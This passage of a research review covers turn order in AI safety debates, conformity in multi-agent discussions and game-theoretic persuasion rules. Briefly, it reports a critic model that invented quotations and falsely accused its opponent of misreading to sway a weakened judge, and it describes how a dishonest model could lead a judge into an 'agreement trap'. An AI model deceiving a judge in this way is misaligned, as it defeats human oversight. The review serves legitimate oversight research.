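| Handicap | Offsets it if the calibration fits | Offsets it if the calibration fits | Evens them out if the calibration fits |
| Random seats | Leaves it | Leaves it | Evens them out in expectation |

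## Do judges decide better after simultaneous or alternating debates?

Two experiments have compared simultaneous and alternating debates on questions with known answers. Judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats in either experiment. Both experiments used AI judges much weaker than current models, and both could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

### The direct comparisons

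Kenton and colleagues ran the larger experiment in 2024, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text that helped answer the question, such as a short story or a Wikipedia article. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The last task combined text with images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for an incorrect one. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

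Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the turn rules. They plot the accuracies with 95% confidence intervals but don't give the numbers in the text. The number of questions indicates roughly how wide the intervals are. If a judge is right on 70% of 128 questions, the interval extends about eight points either way. For the five tasks without a hidden text combined, it extends about four. The researchers usually ran each question twice with the answers swapped, which narrows these intervals somewhat. The experiment would have detected a 15-point difference in accuracy between the turn rules but could have missed a three-point difference.

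Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) made the second comparison in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, using 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini judged debates by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In some versions, the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. The researchers tested simultaneous and alternating debates with two turns and with four, and neither the turn order nor the number of turns had a significant effect. They warn that the problems may have been too simple for a longer exchange to help.

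### An unfair debate can still be accurate

Kenton and colleagues mention that Bob may gain from replying last in an alternating debate, but conclude from the similar accuracies that this is "unimportant". That may be true for accuracy, but similar accuracies don't show that the two seats were equally good. The correct answer was equally likely to go to either seat, so an advantage for Bob would have favoured the correct answer in half the debates and the wrong answer in the other half.

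Suppose the truthful side wins 70% of simultaneous debates, and speaking second multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.5, which turns an even contest into a 60–40 one.

| Turn rule | Truthful side wins |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 70% |
| Alternating, truthful side speaks first | 61% |
| Alternating, truthful side speaks second | 78% |
| Alternating, average of both seats | 69% |

The seats differ by 17 points, but average accuracy falls by less than one point. Neither experiment could have detected a drop that small, so their results are compatible with a large second-speaker advantage like the one Carro and colleagues reported in 2025.

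Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that helps separate the two issues. It compares the score a debater receives for defending the true answer with the score the same debater would receive for defending the false one. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, a single transcript gives both scores, because whatever one side doesn't win goes to the other. In an alternating debate, the two scores come from different transcripts, because a debater who speaks first does so whichever answer they defend.

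In the example above, the first speaker wins 61% of debates when defending the truth and 22% when lying, while the second speaker wins 78% and 39%. Each gains 39 percentage points by defending the truth, compared with 40 in a simultaneous debate, so even the disadvantaged first speaker has almost as much reason to be honest. This incentive becomes much weaker only when the advantage of speaking second is extreme. If the second speaker won 90% of even contests, average accuracy would fall to 58%, and each debater would gain only 16 points by defending the truth.

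### When replies don't help the judge

If judges decide equally well without any replies, there is little for the turn rule to improve.

Several experiments suggest that their judges hardly used the debaters' replies to each other. When Kenton and colleagues cut the debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly, even though debaters in a one-round simultaneous debate can't reply to each other. They also cite two results by Khan and colleagues, whose debaters quoted from stories the judge couldn't read. Extra rounds didn't help there, and judges did better when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. A debater can choose a good quotation without having heard the opponent.

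Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's case. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and six of those had ambiguous questions. Poor arguments by the honest debater explained only three of the 24 errors. A different turn rule might have improved those arguments, but it couldn't have helped a judge who ignored a correct objection.

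The 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues mixed the two turn rules. The proposer first wrote a solution, and the critic read it before deciding whether to agree. Both then gave their speeches simultaneously. Where debate helped, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first response. This gives some support to alternation, because the critic had seen the proposer's solution before responding. However, Elasky and colleagues didn't test a different turn rule, and the critic had to see the solution to have anything to assess.

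Replies helped a judge that couldn't solve the problems alone. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared debates that ended after Bob's criticism to debates in which Alice could answer it. Her answer made the weakened judge more reliable and led to more accurate solutions, nearly as accurate as those produced by training with the normal judge and no answer from Alice. With the normal judge, her answer brought no advantage.

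Both of these formats were alternating, and adding Alice's reply also gave her the last word, so the experiment can't show whether the judge benefited from the reply itself or from hearing Alice last. It does suggest that the turn rule is more likely to matter when the judge depends on the debaters and has to rely on one of them to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who can check the answer unaided has little use for the exchange.

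### How each turn rule could help

The critic's behaviour in those runs shows why a direct reply can be valuable. Facing the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice could expose an invented quotation only after reading it.

Suppose a liar misquotes a story in the second of three rounds. In an alternating debate where the honest debater speaks second, she corrects the quotation in the same round, and the liar has to defend it or drop it in round 3. In a simultaneous debate, she corrects it in round 3 while the liar is making another point, so the judge never learns whether the liar had an answer. If the liar misquotes the story in round 3 instead, the honest debater can correct it only in an alternating debate where she speaks second.

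Alternation also makes it easier to stay on one disputed point. Simultaneous turns split the same number of statements between two lines of argument, as in the vacation debate, so debaters explore neither as deeply. Word limits make this worse. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round, so a debater who used 50 to guess the opponent's next point would have had only 100 left to answer the previous one.

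Simultaneous turns give both sides equal opportunities to attack. A judge doesn't have to wonder whether an objection went unanswered because the debater had no answer or because the debate had ended. Neither side can answer an objection raised in the last round, so both are in the same position. The liar also can't fit a statement to evidence the opponent presents in the same round.

Which advantage matters more depends on the arguments available. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the honest debater wins with probability 0.4 if the rebuttal matches her evidence and 0.9 if it doesn't. One side may now have an all-purpose argument, which works equally well against anything the other side says.

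| All-purpose argument | Truth speaks first | Truth speaks second | Alternating, average | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The honest debater has evidence that wins 0.8 against any rebuttal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The liar has a rebuttal that holds any evidence to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If neither debater has an all-purpose argument, meaning one that works whatever the opponent says, judges are equally accurate on average after simultaneous and alternating debates, even though alternation gives the second speaker an extreme advantage. If the honest debater has such an argument, judges are more accurate after alternating debates, because she loses nothing by speaking first and still gains by speaking second. If the liar has one, such as casting doubt on every source, he benefits from alternation in the same way, so judges are more accurate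 after simultaneous debates.

If true claims usually withstand any reply better than false ones, as the case for debate assumes, this gives alternating debate a small edge. But the example also assumes that both debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge has no position bias, and either assumption may not hold for the language models in the experiments.

### Why accuracies from different studies can't settle it

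Most debate experiments use only one turn rule, so they can show whether debate helps under that rule but not whether another rule would have worked better.

| Study | Turn rule | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | AI model | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Simultaneous | People | 41% | 58% |
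| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Simultaneous | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Simultaneous | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | People | 74%, after hearing a single expert | 84% |

Human judges were right 88% of the time in one simultaneous experiment, 58% in another, and 84% in the mixed format. The two simultaneous experiments used the same turn rule, so the 30-point difference between them shows how much the other features of an experiment matter.

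One of these features is what the judges know at the start. Khan and colleagues asked about stories that the judges hadn't read, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Carro and colleagues had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might judge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. For many judges, the debate therefore had to overcome a mistaken belief rather than supply missing information, and there were no verified quotations from a hidden text to help.

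Whether debates make a judge more or less accurate can depend on the judge. In the 2026 study, with the same debaters and turn rule, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to become less accurate (p = 0.068).

Comparing the improvement over a baseline removes some of these differences, but not enough of them. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both had people judge questions about stories, and both compared debate with a single expert. Debate raised accuracy by ten points in both studies, from 78% to 88% in the first and from 74% to 84% in the second. These equal gains don't show that the turn rule makes no difference, because the debaters were language models in the first study and people in the second, and Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop. An advantage from one of these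 differences could have offset a disadvantage from the turn rule. Kenton and colleagues note that debate was ineffective in the study by Michael and colleagues when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, so the debaters' skill alone can determine whether debate helps.

Researchers' reasons for choosing a turn rule aren't evidence about accuracy either. Carro and colleagues avoided alternating debates in 2026 because their earlier experiment suggested that alternation can bias the judge towards the second speaker. This is a good reason if each verdict has to be fair to both sides, but it doesn't imply that simultaneous debates produce more correct verdicts, since the first and second speakers could have defended the true statement equally often.

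### An experiment that could answer the question

A controlled experiment would change the turn rule and keep everything else the same.

1. Choose questions with known answers on which replies help the judge. A small trial can check this by comparing full debates with opening statements alone.
2. Have two copies of one model debate every question four times, twice under each turn rule, with the true answer in a different seat each time.
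3. Use the same number of statements, the same word limit and the same layout on the page. Bob's statements should appear below Alice's under both rules, so that position bias affects both equally.
4. Give the transcripts to the same kind of judge. A person should read only one debate about each question.
5. Compare the average accuracy under the two rules. Then compare the seats within each rule to see how fair it is to the debaters.

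An additional simultaneous version could have twice as many rounds, with statements half as long. The judge would read the same number of words, but the debaters could follow each dispute as many steps as in the alternating version. If this version matched alternation and the ordinary simultaneous version did not, the likely cause of the difference would be late answers in the ordinary version.

The experiment would need about 630 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between the rules, and about 1,740 to have the same chance of detecting a three-point difference. These figures assume that each question produces one verdict under each rule, and that on a fifth of the questions one verdict is right and the other wrong. With 100 questions, as in the mathematics experiment, the difference would have to be about 12 points for an 80% chance of detection.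 Judging every question twice under each rule, once with the truth in each seat, would somewhat reduce the number of questions needed.

Even a large experiment of this kind would test only how prompted models behave. Kenton and colleagues stress that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after training has converged, and their debaters had received no debate training. Models without this training may not use the strategies that a turn rule rewards, such as saving a claim for the last round or choosing arguments unpredictably.

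To include these effects, researchers could train one copy of a model under each turn rule and then test both copies under both rules. If the copy trained in alternating debates led to better verdicts even in simultaneous ones, the benefit would come from what it had learned, not from the format of the test. The existing training runs can't replace this experiment. Arnesen and colleagues used simultaneous turns and Kenton and colleagues used alternating ones in 2026, but they also used different models, tasks and debater roles.

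## Does speaking order matter when agents discuss instead of compete?

Speaking order also matters when agents are trying to agree on an answer, but the advantage tends to go to the first speaker. The second speaker often accepts what it has heard instead of using it to attack the first, as it could in a zero-sum debate.

### Two meanings of "debate"

Many AI researchers use the term "multi-agent debate" for a method in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. No agent gains from another's loss, and any of them may change its answer.

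*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies, found no generally accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Du and colleagues describe models that debate "to arrive at a common final answer", Chan and colleagues don't require agreement, and Liang and colleagues have the agents argue tit for tat before a judge. The survey also includes the zero-sum debates of Kenton and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. Some studies tested several formats, so the survey counts 151 formats. The agents decided together in 52.3% of these, and a judge decided in 39.1%. A finding about "multi-agent debate" may therefore come from either a cooperative or a competitive format.

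Agents spoke simultaneously in 47.0% of the formats and in sequence in 42.4%, while 8.0% mixed the two. Researchers who used sequences rarely varied the order to test its effect.

### Why the zero-sum results don't carry over

The minimax inequality implies that moving second never hurts a player whose gain is the other's loss. Suppose instead that two agents each score a point if they give the same answer, whatever it is. If they take turns, the second repeats the first's answer and both score. If they speak simultaneously and each picks one of two answers by tossing a coin, they match only half the time. Taking turns is better for both agents, and neither gains an advantage from going first or second.

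Simultaneous turns can also keep willing agents apart. If each finds the other's argument convincing, they may swap answers and still disagree.

Agents can agree on a wrong answer even when they all want the right one and none misleads the others. Conformity, the tendency to adopt answers that others have already given, is enough to make a group less accurate. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and the group takes a majority vote. If each answers alone, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the second and third always repeat the first, the group is right only 70% of the time, because the later votes add no information.

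Ideal agents would each work out their own answer first and then weigh everyone's reasons, so speaking order would make no difference.

### Moral dilemmas under both turn rules

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared the two turn rules on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each dilemma in pairs and chose among five verdicts, such as "not at fault" and "everyone at fault". Each discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The instructions told the models to prioritize finding the correct verdict and not to change their verdict merely to reach agreement.

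In the simultaneous version, which the paper calls synchronous, each model gave its first verdict without seeing the other's. GPT-4.1 then hardly ever changed its mind:

| Pair | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

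In the sequential version, called round-robin, the same model became one of the most compliant. Nearly 90% of discussions ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with about 40% in the reverse order. When neither model could see the other's verdict, the two agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the dilemmas.

GPT-4.1 seems stubborn in the simultaneous version and compliant when it speaks second because it tends to stick to a verdict once it has given one. In the simultaneous version, it has already given its verdict by the time it reads Claude's, whereas when it speaks second, it reads Claude's before giving its own.

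Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these two tendencies with a statistical model of each verdict. It accounts for the dilemma and each language model's general preferences, then estimates how much the odds of a verdict rise if the language model gave it in the previous round, and how much they rise if another has just given it in the current round. The last column below shows how the second effect would change the probability of a verdict that a language model would otherwise give 30% of the time. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in additional discussions.

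| Model | Odds multiplied if it gave the verdict last round | Odds multiplied if another model has just given it | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 18% |

Conformity therefore varies between language models. Hearing a verdict made GPT-4.1 and Gemini much more likely to give it, had almost no effect on Claude, and made DeepSeek less likely to give it, so an agent gains influence by speaking first only if the agents after it tend to conform.

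The outcome of discussions among all three models also depended on who followed whom. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 favoured most, which was that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The researchers also told each model to prioritize convincing the other. In the simultaneous version, the share of discussions without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT-4.1, and to 23.9% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. More than three quarters still ended in agreement. A debater in a zero-sum game would have no reason to agree, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for winning rarely conceded by the end of training. Telling models to be adversarial evidently has much less effect than rewarding them for winning.

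None of these dilemmas has a known right answer, so the experiment can't show which turn rule leads to better verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each discussion only once. They warn that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

### A strong model among weaker ones

*When Order Matters* tests whether the first speaker's influence does any harm, using questions with right answers. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The models discussed 798 multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, for four rounds each, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. In half of the discussions the strong model spoke first in every round, and in the other half it spoke last.

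To measure influence, the researchers first had each model answer alone. They then looked at the questions where the strong and weak models disagreed and the group's final answer matched one of theirs. These made up about 45% of all questions. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group ended up with the strong model's answer.

| | Strong model speaks first | Strong model speaks last |
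|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Speaking first gave the strong model 21 points more influence, but the group was right only about 2.3 points more often. A 21-point shift on 45% of the questions changes the winning side on roughly 9% of all questions. On many of these, either both models must have been wrong or only the weak one right, since accuracy would otherwise have risen by much more.

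The strong model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much more accurate than the others. In the fitted trend, the loss of influence falls from 21 points at the average accuracy gap, which was also 21 points, to about 17 points at a gap of 31. The loss in group accuracy did not change significantly with the gap.

The paper calls this a first-speaker bias, but its design doesn't rule out that the strong model may be yielding to a majority. When it speaks last, it has just heard two copies of the same weaker model, which often give the same answer. Placing the strong model between the two weak ones would help distinguish these explanations, since it would then hear only one of them before its first answer. The strong model was also a version of Gemini Flash in all ten pairings. An older version conformed readily in the moral dilemmas, so a strong model less inclined to conform,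 such as Claude, might lose less by speaking last.

Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable reduced the loss. Its influence when speaking last rose to 68.4%, and group accuracy rose to 68.1%, most of the way to its level when the strong model spoke first. Prompting the strong model to be more agreeable lowered group accuracy by 5.1 points, to about 61.3%, slightly below the 62.3% the strong model achieved alone.

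The position of an answer on the page can have the opposite effect. *When Order Matters* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents read finished answers in different orders, and the answers placed later had more influence. The agents had written these answers independently, so the order could affect only the readers. In a sequential discussion, the first answer also changes what the other agents write. Position bias and order advantage differ in the same way in a debate before a judge.

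### When the effect fades

An early influence doesn't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tested all six speaking orders. In each discussion, every agent gave an opening statement, took part in ten rounds and gave a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

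Speaking order significantly affected average attitudes on three of the four topics: abortion, climate change and gun violence. The early statements of all three agents were further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

The number of rounds may explain part of the difference from the other experiments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped a discussion as soon as the models agreed, so a verdict that the second speaker accepted at once became the result. Bandaru and colleagues always ran all ten rounds. Their agents also shared a model with its own political leaning, and across the experiments the Republican drifted towards the other two. If the model's leaning determines the agents' final attitudes, the opening speaker can affect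 only how they reach them. Announcing the closing statement may also have contributed, since it moved attitudes, especially the Republican's, more than an ordinary final round did.

### Comparisons between formats

Few studies have compared simultaneous and sequential discussion directly. In the studies surveyed by *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Chan and colleagues tried both turn rules with agents that evaluate text, and Wang and colleagues measured how simultaneous discussion affects accuracy and the amount of text the models process. Huang, studying spam detection, and Wen and colleagues, studying software vulnerability assessment, found that agents relied less on one another and kept more diverse views when they spoke simultaneously. This fits the behaviour of GPT-4.1, which kept its own verdict only when it had given one before reading another model's. Diverse answers are useful only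 if the group can then pick the right one, and the survey notes that simultaneous formats leave conflicts to be settled at the end.

### Should unequal agents have an equal say?

In a zero-sum debate, the debaters should be about equally able, so that each can expose the other's lies. A discussion can benefit from members of unequal ability, but treating them alike may waste the strongest member's ability. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, again independently. The table compares a vote among agents who answer alone with discussions in which everyone repeats the first speaker.

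| Group | All answer alone, then vote | All repeat the strongest agent | All repeat an agent chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents at 70% | 78.4% | 70% | 70% |
| One agent at 80%, two at 60% | 74.4% | 80% | 66.7% |

In this example, conformity always reduces accuracy when the agents are equally strong. In the unequal group, equal votes do worse than following the strongest agent, but better than following whoever happens to speak first. Equal voting is therefore a reasonable precaution when nobody knows who is best, but it reduces accuracy when somebody does. Real groups gain less from voting than the table suggests because models tend to make some of the same mistakes, especially when they are copies of one model, as in 81.5% of the surveyed formats.

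Full deference is not the best policy for real models either. In *When Order Matters*, the group was right more often than the strong model alone, even when the strong model spoke last, though alone it had only one attempt at each question. Making the strong model less agreeable and the weak models more agreeable raised the strong model's influence further, to 71.4%, but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The strong model apparently should have made more use of the weak models' contributions.

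In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation between unequal models in front of a weaker judge. They used 620 difficult questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In one format, each model had to defend its original answer. In the other, both looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt the other's answer. The models responded to each other's previous statements in both formats, so neither model had an advantage from speaking order.

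Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read two independent cases with no exchange between the models. The cooperating models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the main judge accepted their shared answer almost every time, so the result depended mostly on which model adopted the other's answer. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than cooperation. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before the discussion, but after it cooperated with GPT-4o, judges were right only about 38% of the time. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

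Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". They assume the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they consider both formats vulnerable to a dishonest model. In the cooperative format, such a model would only have to persuade its partner, because the judge rarely questions an answer the two agents agree on.

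## Which order tells a listener most when speaking time is short?

When there is time for only two arguments, a listener can learn more if one debater opens and the other replies than if both speak at once or one debater gets all the time. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) proved this in *Debates and Decisions* for a small model with 32 possible situations. With the best rule for each format, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion in three situations if the debaters alternate, four if only one speaks, and five on average if they speak simultaneously. The experiments described so far took the judge as given, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein designed the listener's way of deciding together with the turn rule.

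### Five reports and two arguments

In one of their examples, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, and each names which of two television channels, A or B, has the better programmes that day. Alice wants the listener to choose channel A, and Bob wants channel B. Both know all five reports. The listener knows none of them and wants the channel that is better on most days. Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations.

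The debaters can't forge a report, and each may show only reports that favour their own channel. They have time to show two reports in total. If there were time for three, the listener could ask Alice for three reports in favour of A and would never be wrong.

Before the debate, the listener announces which reports will lead to which decision. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a persuasion rule. The debaters then play as well as they can, and a debater who has nothing to show loses. The best rule leads to the wrong channel in the fewest combinations.

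### The best rule for one speaker and for simultaneous turns

If only Alice speaks, the best rule is to choose A when she shows any two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or the reports for both Thursday and Friday. If three or more reports favour A, at least two of them must fall in the same group of days, so Alice always wins when she should. She also wins wrongly in the four combinations where the only reports favouring A are one of the accepted pairs. Accepting any two reports gives the wrong answer in ten combinations, those where exactly two reports favour A, and accepting only reports for two consecutive days gives the wrong answer in five.

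If both speak simultaneously, each shows one report. One of the best rules places the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets Bob win if his day is next to Alice's. Suppose A wins only on Monday and Tuesday. Bob ought to win, but he has to guess which day Alice will show, because he needs Friday if she shows Monday and Wednesday if she shows Tuesday. Both do best to toss a coin, so Alice wins half the time. Ten of the 32 combinations require such a guess, and the listener is wrong in five of them on average.

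Letting Bob hear Alice before he chooses doesn't help if the listener keeps this rule. Bob would then win in all ten combinations, although he deserves to win in only five, so there would still be five errors, all in his favour. The listener has to change which replies count to gain anything from alternating turns.

### The best rule for alternating turns

This is the rule that Glazer and Rubinstein found, with their five numbered aspects written as weekdays:

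| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A wins on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, so Bob has the reports for Wednesday and Thursday. If Alice opens with Tuesday, Bob replies with Wednesday and wins. If she opens with Friday, he replies with Thursday and wins. But if she opens with Monday, he would need to reply with Tuesday, and he can't because Tuesday favours A. Alice therefore opens with Monday and wins, which is the correct result.

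The rule fails for three combinations. If A wins only on Monday and Tuesday, Alice wins by opening with Monday. If A wins only on Wednesday and Thursday, she wins by opening with Wednesday. If A wins on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, Alice loses, because Bob can answer Monday with Tuesday, and Wednesday or Friday with Thursday.

The rule does well because Bob's reply also lets the listener infer what is in reports he doesn't show. Suppose A wins on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. Alice opens with Tuesday, and Bob can show only Monday or Thursday, neither of which counts. He would have shown Wednesday or Friday if he could, so both must favour A. The debaters have shown two reports, but the listener now knows about four days. In a simultaneous debate, Bob's failure to show Wednesday could just mean that he guessed wrong about Alice's opening.

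### Why three errors is the minimum

Alice has only five openings. She wins with an opening if that day and every day Bob could use against it favour A. If she opens with Tuesday, for instance, she wins if Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday all favour A. A persuasion rule can therefore test for at most five sets of days, but Alice should win in all ten combinations where exactly three days favour A.

A set of three days identifies one of these ten combinations. A set of two days covers three of them, but it also lets Alice win when she has only those two days. A single day would be worse still, with five wrong wins. This leaves the following possibilities:

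| Sets with only two days | Combinations where Alice wins wrongly | Three-day combinations the rule misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| One | 1 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Two | 2 | At least 1 | At least 3 |
| Three or more | At least 3 | Possibly none | At least 3 |

The rule above has two sets of two days and reaches the minimum number of errors. Removing Thursday as a reply to Friday gives another rule that reaches it. Alice then wins with Monday, Wednesday and Friday, as she should, but also with Monday and Friday alone. There are still three errors, all in her favour. Glazer and Rubinstein count every error equally, but a listener who would rather wrongly choose A than wrongly choose B should prefer this second rule.

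Under the original rule, Alice wins in 17 of the 32 combinations, even though Bob hears her argument and has the last word. The listener has offset Bob's advantage by limiting which replies count, but a speaker can't generally rely on a listener to do this. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) modeled two-round debates such as trials in *The first and last word in debates* and found that litigants who always share the available witnesses never prefer to present first.

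### The Debate Consistency principle

Suppose Alice shows the Monday report, Bob replies with the Wednesday report, and Alice wins. In another debate, Alice shows the Wednesday report, Bob replies with the Monday report, and Alice wins again. All reports carry equal weight and each debater has shown one, yet the report shown first wins both times.

This violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call Debate Consistency, the principle that if x wins when y is the reply, y can't win when x is the reply. Their later expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, states it more strictly, requiring that for any two arguments exactly one is a persuasive reply to the other. Thursday and Friday violate the stricter version in the opposite way. Each is a successful reply to the other, so Bob wins whichever of the two Alice shows.

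Every optimal rule breaks the principle. Five days form ten pairs, but an optimal rule has at most eight successful replies, so in at least two pairs neither report is a successful reply to the other.

The violation again comes from what Bob doesn't show. When he answers Monday with Wednesday, he reveals that he doesn't have Tuesday. The listener then knows that Monday and Tuesday favour A and Wednesday favours B. A has the majority unless Thursday and Friday both favour B, so the listener can be 75% confident in A. When Bob answers Wednesday with Monday, he reveals that he doesn't have Thursday, which also counts in Alice's favour.

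Glazer and Rubinstein connect this with the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how people in conversation mean more than they literally say. Grice assumed that speakers cooperate, which a listener can't assume in a debate. The listener can still draw the inference, because Bob wants to win and would have used a better reply if he had one.

Students at Tel Aviv University seemed to share the intuition that a reply can be too distant. When an opponent had shown Tuesday's report, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer with Wednesday's rather than Thursday's. In a question about levels of education in capital cities, half of 38 students answered evidence about Bangkok with evidence about Manila, though they could have chosen Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's evidence was about Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. These were small, informal surveys, and they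 asked the students what they would say, not what would persuade them as listeners. Under the optimal rule, Friday is as good an answer to Tuesday as Wednesday is, so the rule isn't simply a preference for close replies.

### Does the listener have to keep to the rule?

Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who has announced a rule need not want to break it after hearing the arguments. Suppose Alice opens with the earliest report that Bob can't successfully answer, or with her earliest report if he can answer them all. Bob replies with his earliest successful answer, or with his earliest report if he has none. If Alice shows Monday and Bob shows Tuesday, for example, five combinations are possible, and A has the majority in only one. Under the rule, the listener chooses B, which is right 80% of the time.

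These strategies form a sequential equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy at any point in the debate. Some exchanges, such as Wednesday answered by Friday, never occur in this equilibrium. For those, the result depends on what Glazer and Rubinstein assume the listener would believe.

The same debate has a worse equilibrium, with seven errors. In it, Alice shows her earliest favourable report, Bob shows his first favourable report from a later day, and the listener counts the days whose winners the two choices reveal. If A wins only on Monday and Tuesday, Alice shows Monday and Bob shows Wednesday. The listener correctly infers that Tuesday favours A, counts two days against one, and wrongly chooses A. An announcement is therefore useful even if the listener would keep to the rule anyway, because the debaters learn from it which equilibrium to play.

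### Rules that people can state

Few listeners would announce a table of permitted replies. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real debates to use rules that people can describe in ordinary words, and their later note calculates what this costs. The five aspects are now people, and the debaters can refer to them only in certain ways:

| What the debaters can refer to | A best rule for Bob's reply | Errors out of 32 |
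|---|---|---|
| Each person individually | A table like the one above | 3 |
| Neighbours in a row of five | He must name a neighbour | 5 |
| Two couples and a single person | He must answer a married person with their partner | 6 |
| Three men and two women | He must name someone of the same sex | 7 |
| A ranking of the five | He must name someone ranked higher | 10 |

In the case of the couples, Alice must also name a married person to win. With three men and two women, a single speaker would do better than two debaters, because the listener could ask Alice for two men or two women who support her case and be wrong in only four combinations. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, likewise remarks that the limits of natural language may remove the advantage of alternating turns. This seriously limits the result, since the lead was only three errors against four.

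### Changing the other assumptions

The rule works only if the evidence is truthful. If Bob could forge reports, he could always reply successfully and would win every debate. The listener would then be wrong in 16 of the 32 combinations, no better than choosing a channel without hearing anyone. Khan and colleagues' experiment used a tool that confirmed quotations, which protects against this kind of forgery, but many claims in a debate have no such check.

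Equal weights matter less. Suppose Monday counts as much as three other days, so A deserves to win if it has Monday and at least one other day, or all four of the others. A single speaker who shows two reports leaves the listener with at least one error, because no two reports can prove that A has all four other days. An alternating debate can avoid errors altogether:

| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he replies with |
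|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday or Friday |
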